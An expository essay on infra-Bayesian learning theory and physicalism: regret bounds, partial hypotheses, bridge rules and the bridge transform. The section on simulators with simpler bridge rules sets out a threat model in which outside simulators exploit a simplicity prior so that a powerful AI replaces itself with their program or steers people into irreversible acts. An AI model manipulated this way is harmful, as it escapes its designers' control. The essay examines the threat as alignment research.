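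The agent can always meet this assumption trivially by including the hypothesis that anything may happen, which is true of every environment. That hypothesis guarantees only what the agent could secure against an all-powerful enemy, which is usually too little to be useful, so the agent needs a true hypothesis with a high maximin value. A class of ordinary environments can't include the hypothesis that anything may happen, because each of its members is either exactly right or false. A learner with partial hypotheses can make them less detailed so that one is true, but its guarantee weakens as it does so.

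Appel and Kosoy's examples show why this could be a good exchange. A household robot may predict its own movements and those of the objects it handles with fixed probabilities, but allow for a wide range of behavior from the people around it. Those people may also react to what the robot did yesterday, which the definition of consistency permits. Other researchers have relaxed realizability by adding a penalty that grows with the distance between the environment and the nearest model. Appel and Kosoy object that this typically requires a model that is nearly right in every state, whereas realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. A partial hypothesis can instead describe the kitchen exactly and place no constraints on what happens in the street.

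Matolcsi doubts that the exchange is as favorable as it looks, because a regret bound limits total loss, and a foolish policy can stay within it. Matolcsi first shows this for an ordinary learner that can choose between action X, which loses nothing, and action Y, which always loses one point. Every hypothesis in the learner's class treats the observed bits as tosses of a coin whose bias may depend on the action. The learner plays Y as long as the bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches to X forever at the first deviation. Its regret is tiny under each hypothesis because the pattern soon breaks, but if the bits actually keep alternating, it loses a point every round.

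A learner with a richer class of hypotheses can still have this problem on other sequences. Hypotheses with finitely many states, for example, can describe alternating bits, but they can't describe a sequence that has a 1 at every square-free position (one whose number isn't divisible by any square above 1) and a 0 everywhere else.

Partial hypotheses help here, as some numbers added to Matolcsi's example show. Suppose the agent loses three points for each 1, whatever it does, and one more point each time it plays Y. It has a bad habit of playing Y while the bits follow the square-free pattern. About 61% of positions are square-free, so while the pattern holds, the agent loses about 1.8 points per round from the bits and one from the habit, or 2.8 in total. If Murphy has no constraints, the worst case is an unbroken run of 1s, in which the agent loses three points per round. The habit doesn't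 increase this worst-case loss, so the regret bound permits it.

We can now add the hypothesis that every bit at a position divisible by 4 or 9 is 0. This is true of the square-free pattern, and a finite-state model can express it. Under this constraint, Murphy can make at most two thirds of the bits 1, which gives a loss of two points per round. The agent loses 2.8 points when its habit is exploited, so the habit now causes large regret, and an agent that learns this class can't have it. A simple, incomplete description of the sequence therefore protects the agent, which no class of complete finite-state descriptions could ensure.

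But this works only because the constraint accounts for most of the agent's good luck. Matolcsi gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and assumes the worst about everything it can't model. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket, and it values these surprises more than an unburned hand. If its true hypotheses guarantee an average of 0.6 and luck raises that to 0.9, it can lose 0.3 per round by touching the stove and still meet the bound. Ruling this out would require a class of hypotheses that explains nearly all the good things that happen, and Matolcsi is skeptical that such a class could fit inside an agent smaller than its environment. The criticism also applies to Appel and Kosoy's later bounds, which use the same kind of benchmark.

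One proposed remedy is a hypothesis that the stove burns and that everything else causes at most a certain loss on average. Matolcsi objects that the hypothesis has to specify the period over which the loss is averaged. If the period is fixed, an environment with ever longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate the hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis changes with the agent's time horizon, and the class of hypotheses may stop being learnable. For example, to test the hypothesis that a stove turns things to gold after burning the agent for half its life, the agent would have to spend half its life being burned.

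Choosing the best policy for a prior, rather than any policy with low regret, prevents some foolish behavior but not all of it. Matolcsi imagines observations that spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long run of rewards if the agent keeps taking the action that loses reward until a certain round. The promise is false, and a new message then makes another. If the agent's prior assigns little probability to other explanations for such messages, it can keep complying for a substantial part of its life. An infra-Bayesian agent can fall for this too, because it reasons that an unconstrained Murphy would simply have harmed it, so only a binding promise could explain the message. A prior that favors simple hypotheses might prevent this, but Matolcsi thinks it might also protect an ordinary Bayesian.

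Kosoy replied that an agent touching the stove may be exploring, as early chemists did when they mixed substances in ways that looked foolish to others. Matolcsi answered that the agent has already been burned many times, and that a change in the weather shouldn't remove the assurance that it will stay away. Kosoy then granted that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argued that natural algorithms wouldn't do it. Such an algorithm picks a hypothesis that fits the evidence and follows the best policy under it, so it touches the stove only if doing so is optimal under some plausible hypothesis.

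That is a reasonable expectation about good algorithms, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Kosoy tried to formulate a stronger requirement, under which the agent would converge to a policy that remains optimal when the hypothesis includes a little noise. The difficulty was that several hypotheses can be true at once, and if one is a more detailed version of another, there may be no policy that is optimal for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, since it can never rule out every way that touching it might help.

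Kosoy considers it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable. Solomonoff's prior restricted to programs with bounded resources almost qualifies, and fails only because certain problems appear to be computationally hard. Kosoy also points to deep learning, where simple algorithms do well across many domains, and to the possibility that agents could represent hypotheses symbolically, as people seem to. These are reasons to look for such a prior, but the success of deep learning doesn't show that any tractable algorithm has low regret against a rich class of partial hypotheses.

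## Why a true hypothesis may still not say where the agent is

The guarantees so far concern an agent that receives observations and sends out actions. Agents with reflective oracles fit this Cartesian framework, as do infra-Bayesian agents whose partial hypotheses constrain only what they observe. A logical inductor can assign probabilities to sentences about webcam images, but its definition doesn't connect it to the machine it runs on. Kosoy and Appel argued in 2021 that such learners have not solved naturalized induction, even if their hypothesis class contains the true hypothesis.

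The laws of physics, as we now understand them, give no observer a special role. They describe particles or quantum fields, and they imply nothing about the top-left pixel of a robot's camera until someone specifies where in the universe the camera is. A Cartesian hypothesis has to predict that pixel, so it needs a bridge rule as well as the laws. The bridge rule picks out the camera, translates its physical state into pixel values, and translates the agent's motor commands into physical changes.

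A true theory of physics doesn't specify where the agent is, so a true Cartesian hypothesis needs an added rule to locate it. Kosoy and Appel object that a simplicity prior penalizes this addition and that the rule presupposes the agent's existence.

### How the problem arose

One post in *Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger 2020), a collection of posts on the problem from around 2014, imagines an agent that occupies the middle tile of a three-by-three grid. Each tile is black, white or gray, and the agent senses its four neighbors as colors. If black always looks cyan, white always looks yellow and gray always looks magenta, the agent needs fairly complicated laws to explain how the tiles change. If gray tiles to the north look cyan instead, it needs only the law that neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades. Both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen, but they predict different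 futures. The agent therefore can't settle the physics before it chooses a bridge rule.

Another post in the series, *The Problem with AIXI*, concludes that Solomonoff induction fails as a foundation for artificial intelligence because it is Cartesian, not because it is uncomputable. Bensinger's examples include an agent that doesn't expect its observations to end, so it drops an anvil on its own computer to see what will happen.

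Solomonoff formalized prediction by specifying which environments a predictor might face, how to score its predictions, and how much weight each environment gets. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) wrote that a formal statement of the problem for an agent inside its world would need the same three things, and that all three were open. Soares also pointed out that a Solomonoff inductor restricted to programs below a certain running time gives probability zero to its own existence, because any program for a world that contains it must run for longer.

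Orseau and Ring had already made a formal proposal in 2012, describing agents embedded to various degrees in the environment's computation. In the most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Soares objected that their definition requires a distribution that already captures our beliefs about the environment. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the most extreme version is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

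### What a bridge rule costs

Kosoy and Appel expect the bridge rule to take more bits to describe than the laws of physics. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that the translation from quantum fields to camera images is "monstrous". Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight. The bridge rules for a robot and for a clump of dust in outer space are also about equally long, so the agent starts out thinking it is about as likely to be one as the other. Physicists prefer simple theories because they expect the world to follow simple laws, but the hypotheses this agent has to compare aren't simple.

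The main reply is that the added length of a bridge rule, which specifies where the agent's observations are in the world, makes little difference to a Solomonoff learner. Suppose the true hypothesis predicts every observation with certainty, and the learner makes a mistake whenever it assigns a probability of one half or less to the bit it then observes. By dominance, a bridge rule of 1,000 bits adds at most 1,000 to the maximum number of mistakes, which is less than the number of bits in a single small camera image.

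Kosoy and Appel reply that practical learners scale much worse. In their example, an agent has to enter an n-digit password. It gets a reward if the password is right and can try again if not. With binary digits, this can take 2^n tries, or about a million for 20 digits. The bound on prediction errors still holds. Before nearly every try, the agent correctly predicts that the try will fail, and its total log loss is about 14. So a bound on prediction errors doesn't bound lost reward in the same way.

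The example doesn't show that bridge rules are as hard to learn as passwords, because a failed guess rules out only one password, while a robot that waves its arm in front of its camera gets thousands of relevant bits at once. Computation may be the greater obstacle, since a practical learner has to evaluate more candidates when the true hypothesis is longer.

The retort also concerns prediction rather than action. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that AIXI, unlike a Solomonoff predictor, may never overcome a poor choice of programming language for its hypotheses. This happens because AIXI explores too little, as with the dogmatic priors in matching pennies, so more exploration could help even an agent that remains Cartesian.

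The limit on mistakes also doesn't determine when they happen. If a false hypothesis makes the same predictions as the true one until a certain day, no evidence before that day can distinguish them. One of the permitted mistakes may then be irreversible.

### A towel over the camera

Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, and every pixel goes black for the first time. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics continues. Another is that ordinary physics holds until every pixel is black, when the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes.

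A scientist would dismiss the second hypothesis because nothing about one camera could matter to the laws of physics. Writing the exception into those laws would require describing the camera in terms of particles, which would take a great many bits. But a Cartesian hypothesis already contains a bridge rule that produces the pixels, so adding "if they are all black" takes few bits.

If the addition takes 20 bits, the strange hypothesis has about a millionth of the ordinary one's weight. The agent won't expect the towel to break physics, but it takes the possibility far more seriously than it should. Experience with an uncovered camera can't change the relative weights, because both hypotheses predict the same images. Covering the camera once would refute the strange hypothesis, but similar ones about a white screen, a striped screen, or a second towel could still affect the agent's choices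 if they predict a large enough reward or loss.

### Theories that explain why the agent exists

People give a theory credit for explaining how they came to exist. Evolution does this and also makes useful predictions, for example that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. Soares listed how a reasoner's existence should affect its beliefs among the questions that a theory of naturalized induction might answer.

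Two theories can predict the same observations for a given kind of agent even if such agents appear in nearly every world under the first theory and in only one world in 10^100 under the second. Anyone who counts their own existence as evidence will strongly favor the first. A Cartesian agent can't use this evidence, because each of its hypotheses begins with the agent already receiving observations. A program for the second theory can simulate random worlds until one contains the agent, and only then start outputting observations. The instruction to do this takes few bits, however improbable the agent is, so the theory avoids nearly all of the penalty for making the agent improbable.

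Kosoy told Filan that a Cartesian agent can't reason about what happened before it existed, which seems too strong. A hypothesis can simulate the world from long before the agent appeared, and the agent can observe fossils just as it observes anything else. It can therefore learn about evolution, but it can't count its own existence as evidence for evolution.

### Simulators with simpler bridge rules

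The strangest of the four difficulties is based on an argument that Kosoy credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In this scenario, the inhabitants of a universe with simple laws want to influence ours. They work out that we are building a powerful AI that uses a simplicity prior, and they simulate what it would observe. They write the results somewhere easy to describe in terms of their physics, such as their equivalent of electron spins.

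The AI now has two hypotheses that explain its observations. In the first, it is a computer on Earth, and the hypothesis includes a long bridge rule for its camera. In the second, it is in the simulation, and the bridge rule only reads off the spins. If this makes the second hypothesis 100 bits shorter overall, the AI favors it by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

As long as the simulation matches what happens on Earth, no observation counts against it. The simulators can then choose one moment to depart from reality. For example, their simulation might predict a wonderful outcome if the AI replaces itself with a program they have designed, and a terrible one if it doesn't. By the time the prediction fails, the AI has already replaced itself. Filan described a version in which the AI expects disaster if it ever departs from a given policy, so it never tests the prediction. Kosoy thinks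 restricting the AI to forecasts doesn't remove the danger, because the simulators could choose forecasts that lead people to do something irreversible.

The argument is informal and depends on strong assumptions. The AI has to predict the simulators' motives in some detail, and the description of their universe, including how to find the right simulation in it, must be short enough to preserve the advantage. If these conditions hold, though, the main objection to the argument fails, because even a single mistake, well within the AI's limit, would be enough.

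A different prior might remove the advantage, but *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives reason to doubt that a speed prior would. A speed prior gives less weight to slow programs, which would seem to count against a hypothesis that contains a whole extra civilization. But instead of simulating the civilization step by step, the hypothesis can use a short, fast program that reasons abstractly about what such a civilization would do.

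### Why universality does not settle the matter

Solomonoff's prior dominates every computable prior, which suggests that AIXI must do about as well as an agent that reasons about physics from the start. Kosoy and Appel grant part of this for selfish agents, which care only about their own observations. They call an agent that uses their alternative a physicalist. They agree that one can redescribe a selfish physicalist as a Cartesian agent with an unusual prior.

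A physicalist expects to see a red room if the universe runs the agent's own program with a red room as input. Stating this as a Cartesian hypothesis requires writing out the agent's source code. AIXI is uncomputable and has no finite source code, so it can't include the hypothesis. A computable agent can, but each bit of its code lowers the hypothesis's prior weight. Kosoy and Appel cite a result that an agent's intelligence, as measured by Solomonoff's prior, can't exceed a limit set by the length of its shortest description. Highly intelligent Cartesian agents therefore have long programs, give physicalism little prior weight, and need a lot of data to learn it.

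The same argument works in reverse, because a physicalist also has to include its own source code to describe a Cartesian world. An intelligent physicalist therefore gives little weight to dualism. The argument shows that the two starting points differ, but not which is better. The case for physicalism depends on agents in our world being made of the same matter as everything else.

A Cartesian agent might also avoid having to write out its own code. Kosoy told Filan that if the agent has a computer to experiment with, the computer may be able to run a short version of the agent's program, which the agent can then refer to instead. Kosoy's toy example was AIXI with a computer that has a halting oracle. Some Cartesian agents might therefore discover physicalism for themselves, although Kosoy still expects advantages from starting with it.

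A commenter on Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014) had made a similar point without the mathematics. People start out as intuitive dualists but learn that drugs and injuries affect the mind. A smart enough learner could likewise add a model of itself to its model of the world, provided it survives the experiences it learns from.

### Framework or prior?

The number of bits needed to specify where the agent is depends mainly on the prior. Kosoy and Appel suggest that one could measure a hypothesis's length relative to the agent's source code, so that mentioning the code adds almost no bits. For selfish agents, this might make dualism and physicalism roughly equivalent. Designers could also build in the correct bridge rule so that it adds no bits, but Bensinger argued against treating any such rule as certain, since the designers may be wrong about it and the agent's hardware may change.

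The towel problem is similar. A prior could penalize each exception according to how hard it is to describe physically. Such a prior would have to separate each hypothesis's physics from its bridge rule, which Solomonoff's prior doesn't do, but the agent could still be Cartesian. The simulators' advantage also comes from the complexity penalty on bridge rules. Kosoy and Appel say that simulators could still attack physicalist agents, but that the false hypothesis would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one.

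The problem of origins is closer to a fault in the framework, because no Cartesian hypothesis can represent the possibility that the agent never existed. One could still multiply each theory's prior weight by the probability that it produces the agent. But calculating that probability requires a way to recognize the agent in a physical world, which is the problem naturalized induction was supposed to solve.

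For a selfish agent, then, most of the argument against the Cartesian framework is a reason to use a better prior. Kosoy similarly told Filan that physicalism mostly provides something like a better prior, though not exactly that.

Soares described a game in which no change of prior can fix the agent's problem. An agent can take one prize from a box, or all ten if it cracks the box open with a very demanding computation. A thermometer triggers the destruction of the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot. The agent's winnings therefore depend on how it computes its action as well as on which action it takes. A Cartesian environment receives only the action, so none of the agent's hypotheses can express that a cooler way of computing the same action would have saved the prizes.

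## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: computing which programs the universe runs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel published in 2021, replaces Cartesian hypotheses with hypotheses about the whole physical world. These hypotheses have no separate channel for the agent's actions and observations. The agent has to locate itself in the world they describe by working out whether the universe runs the agent's program, and on which inputs.

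### Hypotheses about physics and computation

A physicalist agent is uncertain about the outputs of programs as well as about the physical world.

Let R be a finite set of programs and Σ a finite set of possible outputs. A computational universe is a function that assigns an output to every program in R, and Γ = Σ^R is the set of all such functions. Ten programs that each output one bit give 2^10 = 1,024 computational universes. If all ten programs halt, only one of these universes is correct, but an agent without the time to run the programs doesn't know which. A computational universe also assigns outputs to programs that never halt. Kosoy told Filan that this does no harm because no observation can contradict the invented output.

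Each hypothesis has its own finite set Φ of possible states of the physical world. One hypothesis might use particles and another quantum fields. A single state can describe an entire history. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the example of Φ as the set of all possible histories of a grid of two-state cells.

A physicalist hypothesis, written Θ, is a set of joint beliefs about Γ and Φ. Each member distributes weight over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. The rest of the theory depends on the links these beliefs can express between computations and physical states. For example, if someone has typed a long calculation into a computer, the agent may know neither the true result nor the number that will appear on the screen, but it can still believe that they are equal.

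Like a partial hypothesis, Θ is convex, and the agent assigns no probabilities to its members. But Kosoy and Appel also allow members whose weights sum to less than one, because the next step of the theory removes weight. Lowering the weights in any member gives another member, and at least one member must be a full probability distribution. The agent now minimizes its worst-case expected loss instead of maximizing its worst-case expected reward. As long as losses aren't negative, the lighter members of Θ never make the worst case worse.

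### The bridge transform

The bridge transform adds a third item to each pair, a set α of the computational universes that the physical state leaves open. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* illustrates this with a program that multiplies 7 by 9. If every computational universe in α gives the answer 63, the universe runs this program. If one of them gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing in the physical world can depend on the answer, so nobody has, for example, entered the multiplication into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

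A set of computational universes can also express more than a list of programs can. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when two one-bit programs give the same output. If the lamp is on, α contains the universes in which both programs output 0 and those in which both output 1. The lamp's state therefore determines that the outputs are equal, but not what they are.

Write 2^Γ for the set of all subsets of Γ, and el_Γ for the set of pairs (y, α) in which y belongs to α. Under Definition 1.1, a weighting θ of the triples (y, α, x) belongs to the transform Br(Θ) if and only if:

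1. supp θ ⊆ el_Γ × Φ
2. pr_{Γ×Φ} χ_{el_Γ×Φ} (s × id)_* θ ∈ Θ, for every function s from Γ to Γ

The first condition means that θ gives weight only to triples in which y is in α, so the physical state never rules out the true outputs. The second condition must hold for every function s. We replace each y with s(y), leaving α and x unchanged, and delete every triple in which the new computational universe s(y) isn't in α. We then add up the remaining weight on each pair (s(y), x), ignoring α. The result must be a member of Θ.

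This is a substitution test. If the physical state is compatible with every universe in α, then swapping one of those universes for another while keeping the physical state fixed should give a result that the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis doesn't allow it, the state carried information about the outputs, and α was too large.

Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mainly by the properties they could prove for it. For example, adding a mathematical fact to the hypothesis before the transform has the same effect as adding it afterwards. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later application of the theory, calls the framework tentative and says that using every function s is not fully principled. A computational universe is a list of outputs, one for each program, and an arbitrary function from Γ to Γ ignores that structure. Most of the paper's results need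 only, for any two universes, a function that maps one to the other, so they might still hold if the definition changed.

### A lamp and a program

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and an agent's uncertainty about the output is entirely Knightian. A lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 0, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 1. The set α of outputs compatible with the physical state can be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}. The universe runs the program in the first two cases, but in the third the program counts as not run.

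To see whether the universe could be certain not to run this program, suppose a member of the transform has output 0, the lamp on with probability 0.9, and α = {0, 1} throughout. Replacing output 0 with output 1 deletes nothing and leaves the lamp on with probability 0.9. But Θ requires that probability to be 0.2 when the output is 1, so this candidate fails the test.

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* restates the second condition as a family of inequalities, two of which are enough to find the limit:

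- Replace every output with 1. The weight on "not run, lamp on" moves to "output 1, lamp on", where Θ allows at most 0.2.
- Replace every output with 0. The weight on "not run, lamp off" moves to "output 0, lamp off", where Θ allows at most 0.1.

The weight on "not run" therefore can't exceed 0.3. A simple machine reaches this limit. In 30% of cases, it doesn't run the program and turns the lamp on with probability 2/3. In the other 70%, it runs the program and turns the lamp on only if the output is 0. The lamp is therefore on with probability 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 if the program's output is 0, and 0.2 if it is 1, as required.

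Proposition 2.6 gives the general rule for one program with two outputs and complete Knightian uncertainty between them. The upper probability of "not run", which is the highest weight that any member of the transform gives that event, is one minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Here it is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7, so the upper probability is 0.3.

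If the lamp is on when the output is 0 and off when it is 1, the distance is 1 and the upper probability of "not run" is 0, so the universe certainly runs the program. If the lamp is on with probability 0.6 whatever the output, the distance is 0 and the upper probability of "not run" is 1.

These numbers are upper limits. Another machine could run the program every time and then disturb the lamp at random, with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The transform can establish that the universe runs a program but never that it doesn't, so it allows for this machine too. Because the upper probability that the universe runs the agent on some history is always 1, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* measures the upper probability that it does not.

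The limit also depends on how finely Φ describes the world. If the physical states included the memory chip of the second machine, they would show that the program had run, and the upper probability of "not run" would fall from 0.3 to 0. Kosoy and Appel prove that a finer description never loses information about which programs the universe runs, and that extra detail adds no such information if it depends on the programs only through the coarser description.

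Averaging hypotheses can hide a program, as a coarse description can. Suppose one hypothesis says the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1, and another says it is on exactly when the output is 0. Under either hypothesis, the universe runs the program. But if the agent averaged them with equal weights before applying the transform, the lamp could be on half the time whatever the output, and the program could count as not run. The agent therefore applies the transform to each hypothesis separately, then averages the results using its prior weights. It would have to do this anyway, because the hypotheses may describe the physical world in different terms.

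*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part II* proves that when all the sets are finite, small changes in the hypothesis have small effects. For example, lamp probabilities of 0.89 and 0.21 would raise the upper probability of "not run" only to 0.32. With continuous states, a small change can have a large effect. If a needle points to exactly 0 for one output and to a tiny positive number for the other, the distributions don't overlap, and the universe certainly runs the program. If the positive number shrinks to 0, the upper probability of "not run" jumps from 0 to 1, because the transform takes into account whether physical states differ but not how much.

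### Why one probability is not enough

The lamp calculation relied on Knightian uncertainty about the output. Suppose instead that the agent gives each output a probability of exactly one half, and that the lamp ignores the program. Nothing visible then indicates that the universe runs the program, so one would expect the transform to allow for "not run".

Let u be the weight on "not run", and let v₀ and v₁ be the weights on "run, with output 0" and "run, with output 1". Replacing every output with 0 puts a weight of u + v₀ on output 0, and the agent's belief allows at most one half there. Replacing every output with 1 gives the same limit for u + v₁. Adding the two inequalities gives 2u + v₀ + v₁ ≤ 1. In a full probability distribution, u + v₀ + v₁ = 1, so u must be 0.

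Every full probability distribution in the transform therefore assigns probability one to the universe running the program, although nothing physical depends on it. Members with a total weight below one can give "not run" a weight of up to one half here, so the breakdown isn't quite complete. A range of probabilities gives an intermediate result. If the agent allows any probability from 0.4 to 0.6 for output 0, then by the same calculation full distributions can give "not run" a weight of up to 0.2.

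This happens because a definite probability is information about the output. Moving all the weight onto one output contradicts that information, so the substitution test gives the same result as if the physical world contained information about the output. According to Kosoy, asking whether the universe runs a program is meaningful only if one has Knightian uncertainty about the program's result. For example, the universe always counts as running 2 + 2 for anyone who already knows the sum.

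The third charge is connected to the rest of infra-Bayesianism mainly because an agent with an ordinary prior, including one with a reflective oracle, can't adopt only the bridge transform. Its definite probabilities for every program would make nearly every program count as running.

Another question is whether there is an objective fact about which programs the universe runs. If a hypothesis includes a mathematical fact, the transform treats that fact as settled by physics, but the hypothesis seems to be only the agent's opinion. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the universe. Once it has learned the fact, its memory is a physical record of it, and a second agent who knows that the first is a rational physicalist has to agree. They offer this as a possible sense in which running is objective and hope for a formal theory of it. So far no theorem shows that two physicalists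 in the same world will eventually agree on which programs it runs.

### How the agent finds itself

Let G be the agent's own program, which takes a history of actions and observations and outputs the next action. A program can obtain its own source code by a standard technique called quining, so the agent can include G among the programs in R.

In Kosoy's example, the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers two possibilities, that G raises its left hand on seeing a red room and that G raises its right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the universe runs G with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts this experience.

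The lamp calculation applies here too. Suppose that under some hypothesis there is a 10% chance that a robot running G stands in a red room, and otherwise the planet is empty. G's two possible outputs then lead to distributions that differ only in that 10%, so their distance is 0.1, and the upper probability that the universe doesn't run G on this input is 0.9. The calculation doesn't translate the red room into pixels, but the hypothesis does have to make the robot's hand depend on G's output. When Filan asked how much work it takes to specify such links, Kosoy answered that the prior should include every possible link, as well as the possibility of no link, and be narrowed down by evidence.

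It makes no difference whether a universe runs G once or eighty times on a given history, because the question is only whether anything physical depends on the output. Kosoy thinks a theory shouldn't need to distinguish one copy from two, since no clear line separates them. Two servers in different rooms seem to be two copies of an AI, but it is less clear how to count two servers side by side, one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or a computer with thicker wires. The theory does distinguish copies with different histories, so a hypothesis can have the universe run G on both a red room and a green one.

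### Which memories the agent acts on

To compare policies, the agent supposes that G follows each in turn and calculates the worst expected loss. This also requires Knightian uncertainty about the agent's own behavior. Suppose the agent instead believed that it would raise its left hand with probability 0.99. To evaluate raising its right hand, it would keep only the members of the transform in which it does so, and these have a total weight of at most 0.01. Even if raising the right hand caused a full unit of loss, the calculated loss would be at most 0.01. The agent would then prefer a disastrous action only because it had considered the action unlikely.

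Kosoy and Appel reject the obvious way to suppose that G follows a policy π, which is to require G to output what π prescribes on every history. This requirement resembles updateless decision theory. They object that someone could simulate the agent with false memories. If the agent had to take account of what it would do in all such simulations, it could never rely on its memory, and no learning guarantee would be possible.

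Definition 1.5 therefore imposes the policy only on real memories. Given a computational universe y and a set α, a history h counts as real if it meets two conditions:

1. At every earlier point in h, all the universes in α agree that G takes the action recorded there.
2. Whatever the agent's computer displayed in h agrees with the outputs in y.

The supposition that G follows π then covers exactly those pairs (y, α) in which G does what π prescribes on every real history. For instance, an agent might remember seeing a red room, raising its left hand, and then seeing a green room. If the universe never runs G on the red room, or if G would have raised its right hand there, the memory isn't real. The agent treats what G does next as an external event it doesn't control.

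Filan asked whether sleep or general anesthesia would break the chain. Kosoy replied that neither would, because the continuity is logical, not physical. The next observation only has to follow the last one in the agent's record.

A history can pass the test even if its observations are fabricated. If a simulator runs G from its first step and shows it invented scenes, the resulting histories pass, provided the agent's computer still gives correct answers. The definition therefore excludes a copy that starts with a fabricated past, but not one that has been simulated from its first step.

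Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative. The only result supporting it so far is that the supposition depends on what π does on histories it could produce, not on histories containing actions it would never take. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also acknowledges that formal guarantees and learning need further assumptions, such as an uncorrupted memory. An agent that is part of the physical world can't take it for granted that its memory is uncorrupted.

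### Attaching losses to computations

A physicalist agent can't define its losses directly on physical states, because each hypothesis describes them differently. An agent that wants paperclips may have a best theory that describes only quantum fields. Its designers could add a rule that translates fields into paperclips, but this would be another bridge rule, with the same problems.

Kosoy and Appel instead attach losses to pairs (y, α), which describe the outputs of programs and which programs the universe runs. All hypotheses share these pairs, whatever their physics. A selfish agent's losses concern G itself. For example, the agent might want the universe to run G on a history in which it takes a pleasant bath. If the universe runs G on several separate histories, only the one with the lowest loss counts, and if a history breaks off, the agent assumes the worst continuation. This choice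 fits the original theory's requirement that running more programs never makes matters worse.

Other agents can care about things they never observe. Kosoy and Appel work out the case of an agent that wants gliders, which are small moving patterns in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. A region of the grid's history counts as real if the universe runs the automaton's rule on it and it includes all the earlier cells that could have affected it. The agent then counts the gliders. For an agent that wants diamonds, one picks a theory of physics in which diamond has a definition, then treats that theory like the automaton. The original account left open how to do this when the theory involves chance.

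A philosophical drawback of this approach is that an agent whose losses depend only on computations can't distinguish a thing from a simulation of it. Filan described a quantum world containing a simulation of a classical one, and a classical world containing a simulation of a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that the agent's losses would be the same in both. Someone who wants real diamonds rather than a detailed simulation of them doesn't have preferences of this kind. Kosoy thinks some people may find it liberating not to worry about whether they live in a simulation. That is a reason to accept the assumption, but it doesn't show that the assumption is true.

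### Does the theory agree with the Cartesian one?

If a world has a fixed line between agent and environment, physicalism should give the same answers as the older Cartesian theory. Kosoy and Appel prove that it does for causal hypotheses, in which the environment responds to the agent's actions but not to its policy as a whole. To translate such a hypothesis, they use complete histories of actions and observations as the physical states and assume total Knightian uncertainty about the agent's policy. Under the transform, the universe then runs G on exactly the histories that occur. For a selfish agent, every policy has the same worst expected loss as in the Cartesian setting (Corollary 4.3).

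Suppose that raising the left hand leads to a warm bath with probability at least 0.9, and raising the right hand leads to one with probability at least 0.2. A cold bath has a loss of 1. The worst-case expected loss is then 0.1 for the left hand and 0.8 for the right, and the physicalist calculation gives the same numbers.

Corollary 4.5 extends this to an agent with a computer that can run other programs, as long as beliefs about those programs don't depend on the agent's policy. Both results require anything the computer displays to be correct. This requirement and the assumption that the hypothesis is causal together prevent the agent from using the computer to simulate itself on any history except its actual past.

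Agreement fails when something else simulates the agent. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, runs G to find out what the agent would have done on tails, then treats the agent accordingly. In the Cartesian theory, the agent bears only the loss from heads. But the universe has now run G on tails as well, so a selfish physicalist can also incur the loss from tails, even though the coin landed heads. Kosoy and Appel call this an artifact and expect that agents with unselfish losses could avoid it, but they leave the proof to future work. The failure affects the predictor problems that infra-Bayesianism was originally developed to handle.

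Kosoy told Filan about preliminary work on quantum mechanics in which each measurable quantity follows the standard quantum probabilities, but there is Knightian uncertainty about the correlations between them. Kosoy expected the bridge transform to reproduce the usual predictions with only one universe, and multiple copies of the agent to appear only in unusual experiments that the agent performs on itself.

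*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* works this out for a simplified agent with a memory tape. The result doesn't agree exactly with the Copenhagen interpretation, in which each observation has one outcome. The claim that the universe runs only one copy of the agent is also false, and the paper describes its result as a form of the many-worlds interpretation. A weaker relation to Copenhagen holds. The upper probability that the universe doesn't run the agent on a given observation is close to 1 if the standard theory makes that observation very unlikely, and close to 0 if it makes it very likely. Expected losses can also differ between the two interpretations, even in the long run if one early step has permanent consequences.

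### What becomes of the difficulties with bridge rules

A physicalist hypothesis contains no bridge rule by definition, so this part of the solution needs no theorem. Kosoy and Appel infer that such hypotheses avoid the complexity penalty and that agents should learn them faster. This inference is informal because they hadn't defined a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses, which is needed to compare the hypotheses' lengths. Kosoy has suggested adapting Solomonoff's construction, with an oracle as the source of Knightian uncertainty.

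Some of the difficulty may also reappear as a computational problem. Suppose that, under a short hypothesis, the physical state follows the output of one program that computes the laws of physics. The transform shows that the universe runs that program. But if the agent is completely uncertain about how G's outputs relate to that program's, the two can vary independently, and the transform doesn't show that the universe runs G. To find itself, the agent has to work out that the laws, applied to its surroundings, carry out its own code. This is a mathematical fact and need not lengthen the description of physics, but an agent with limited computing power may find it very hard to establish.

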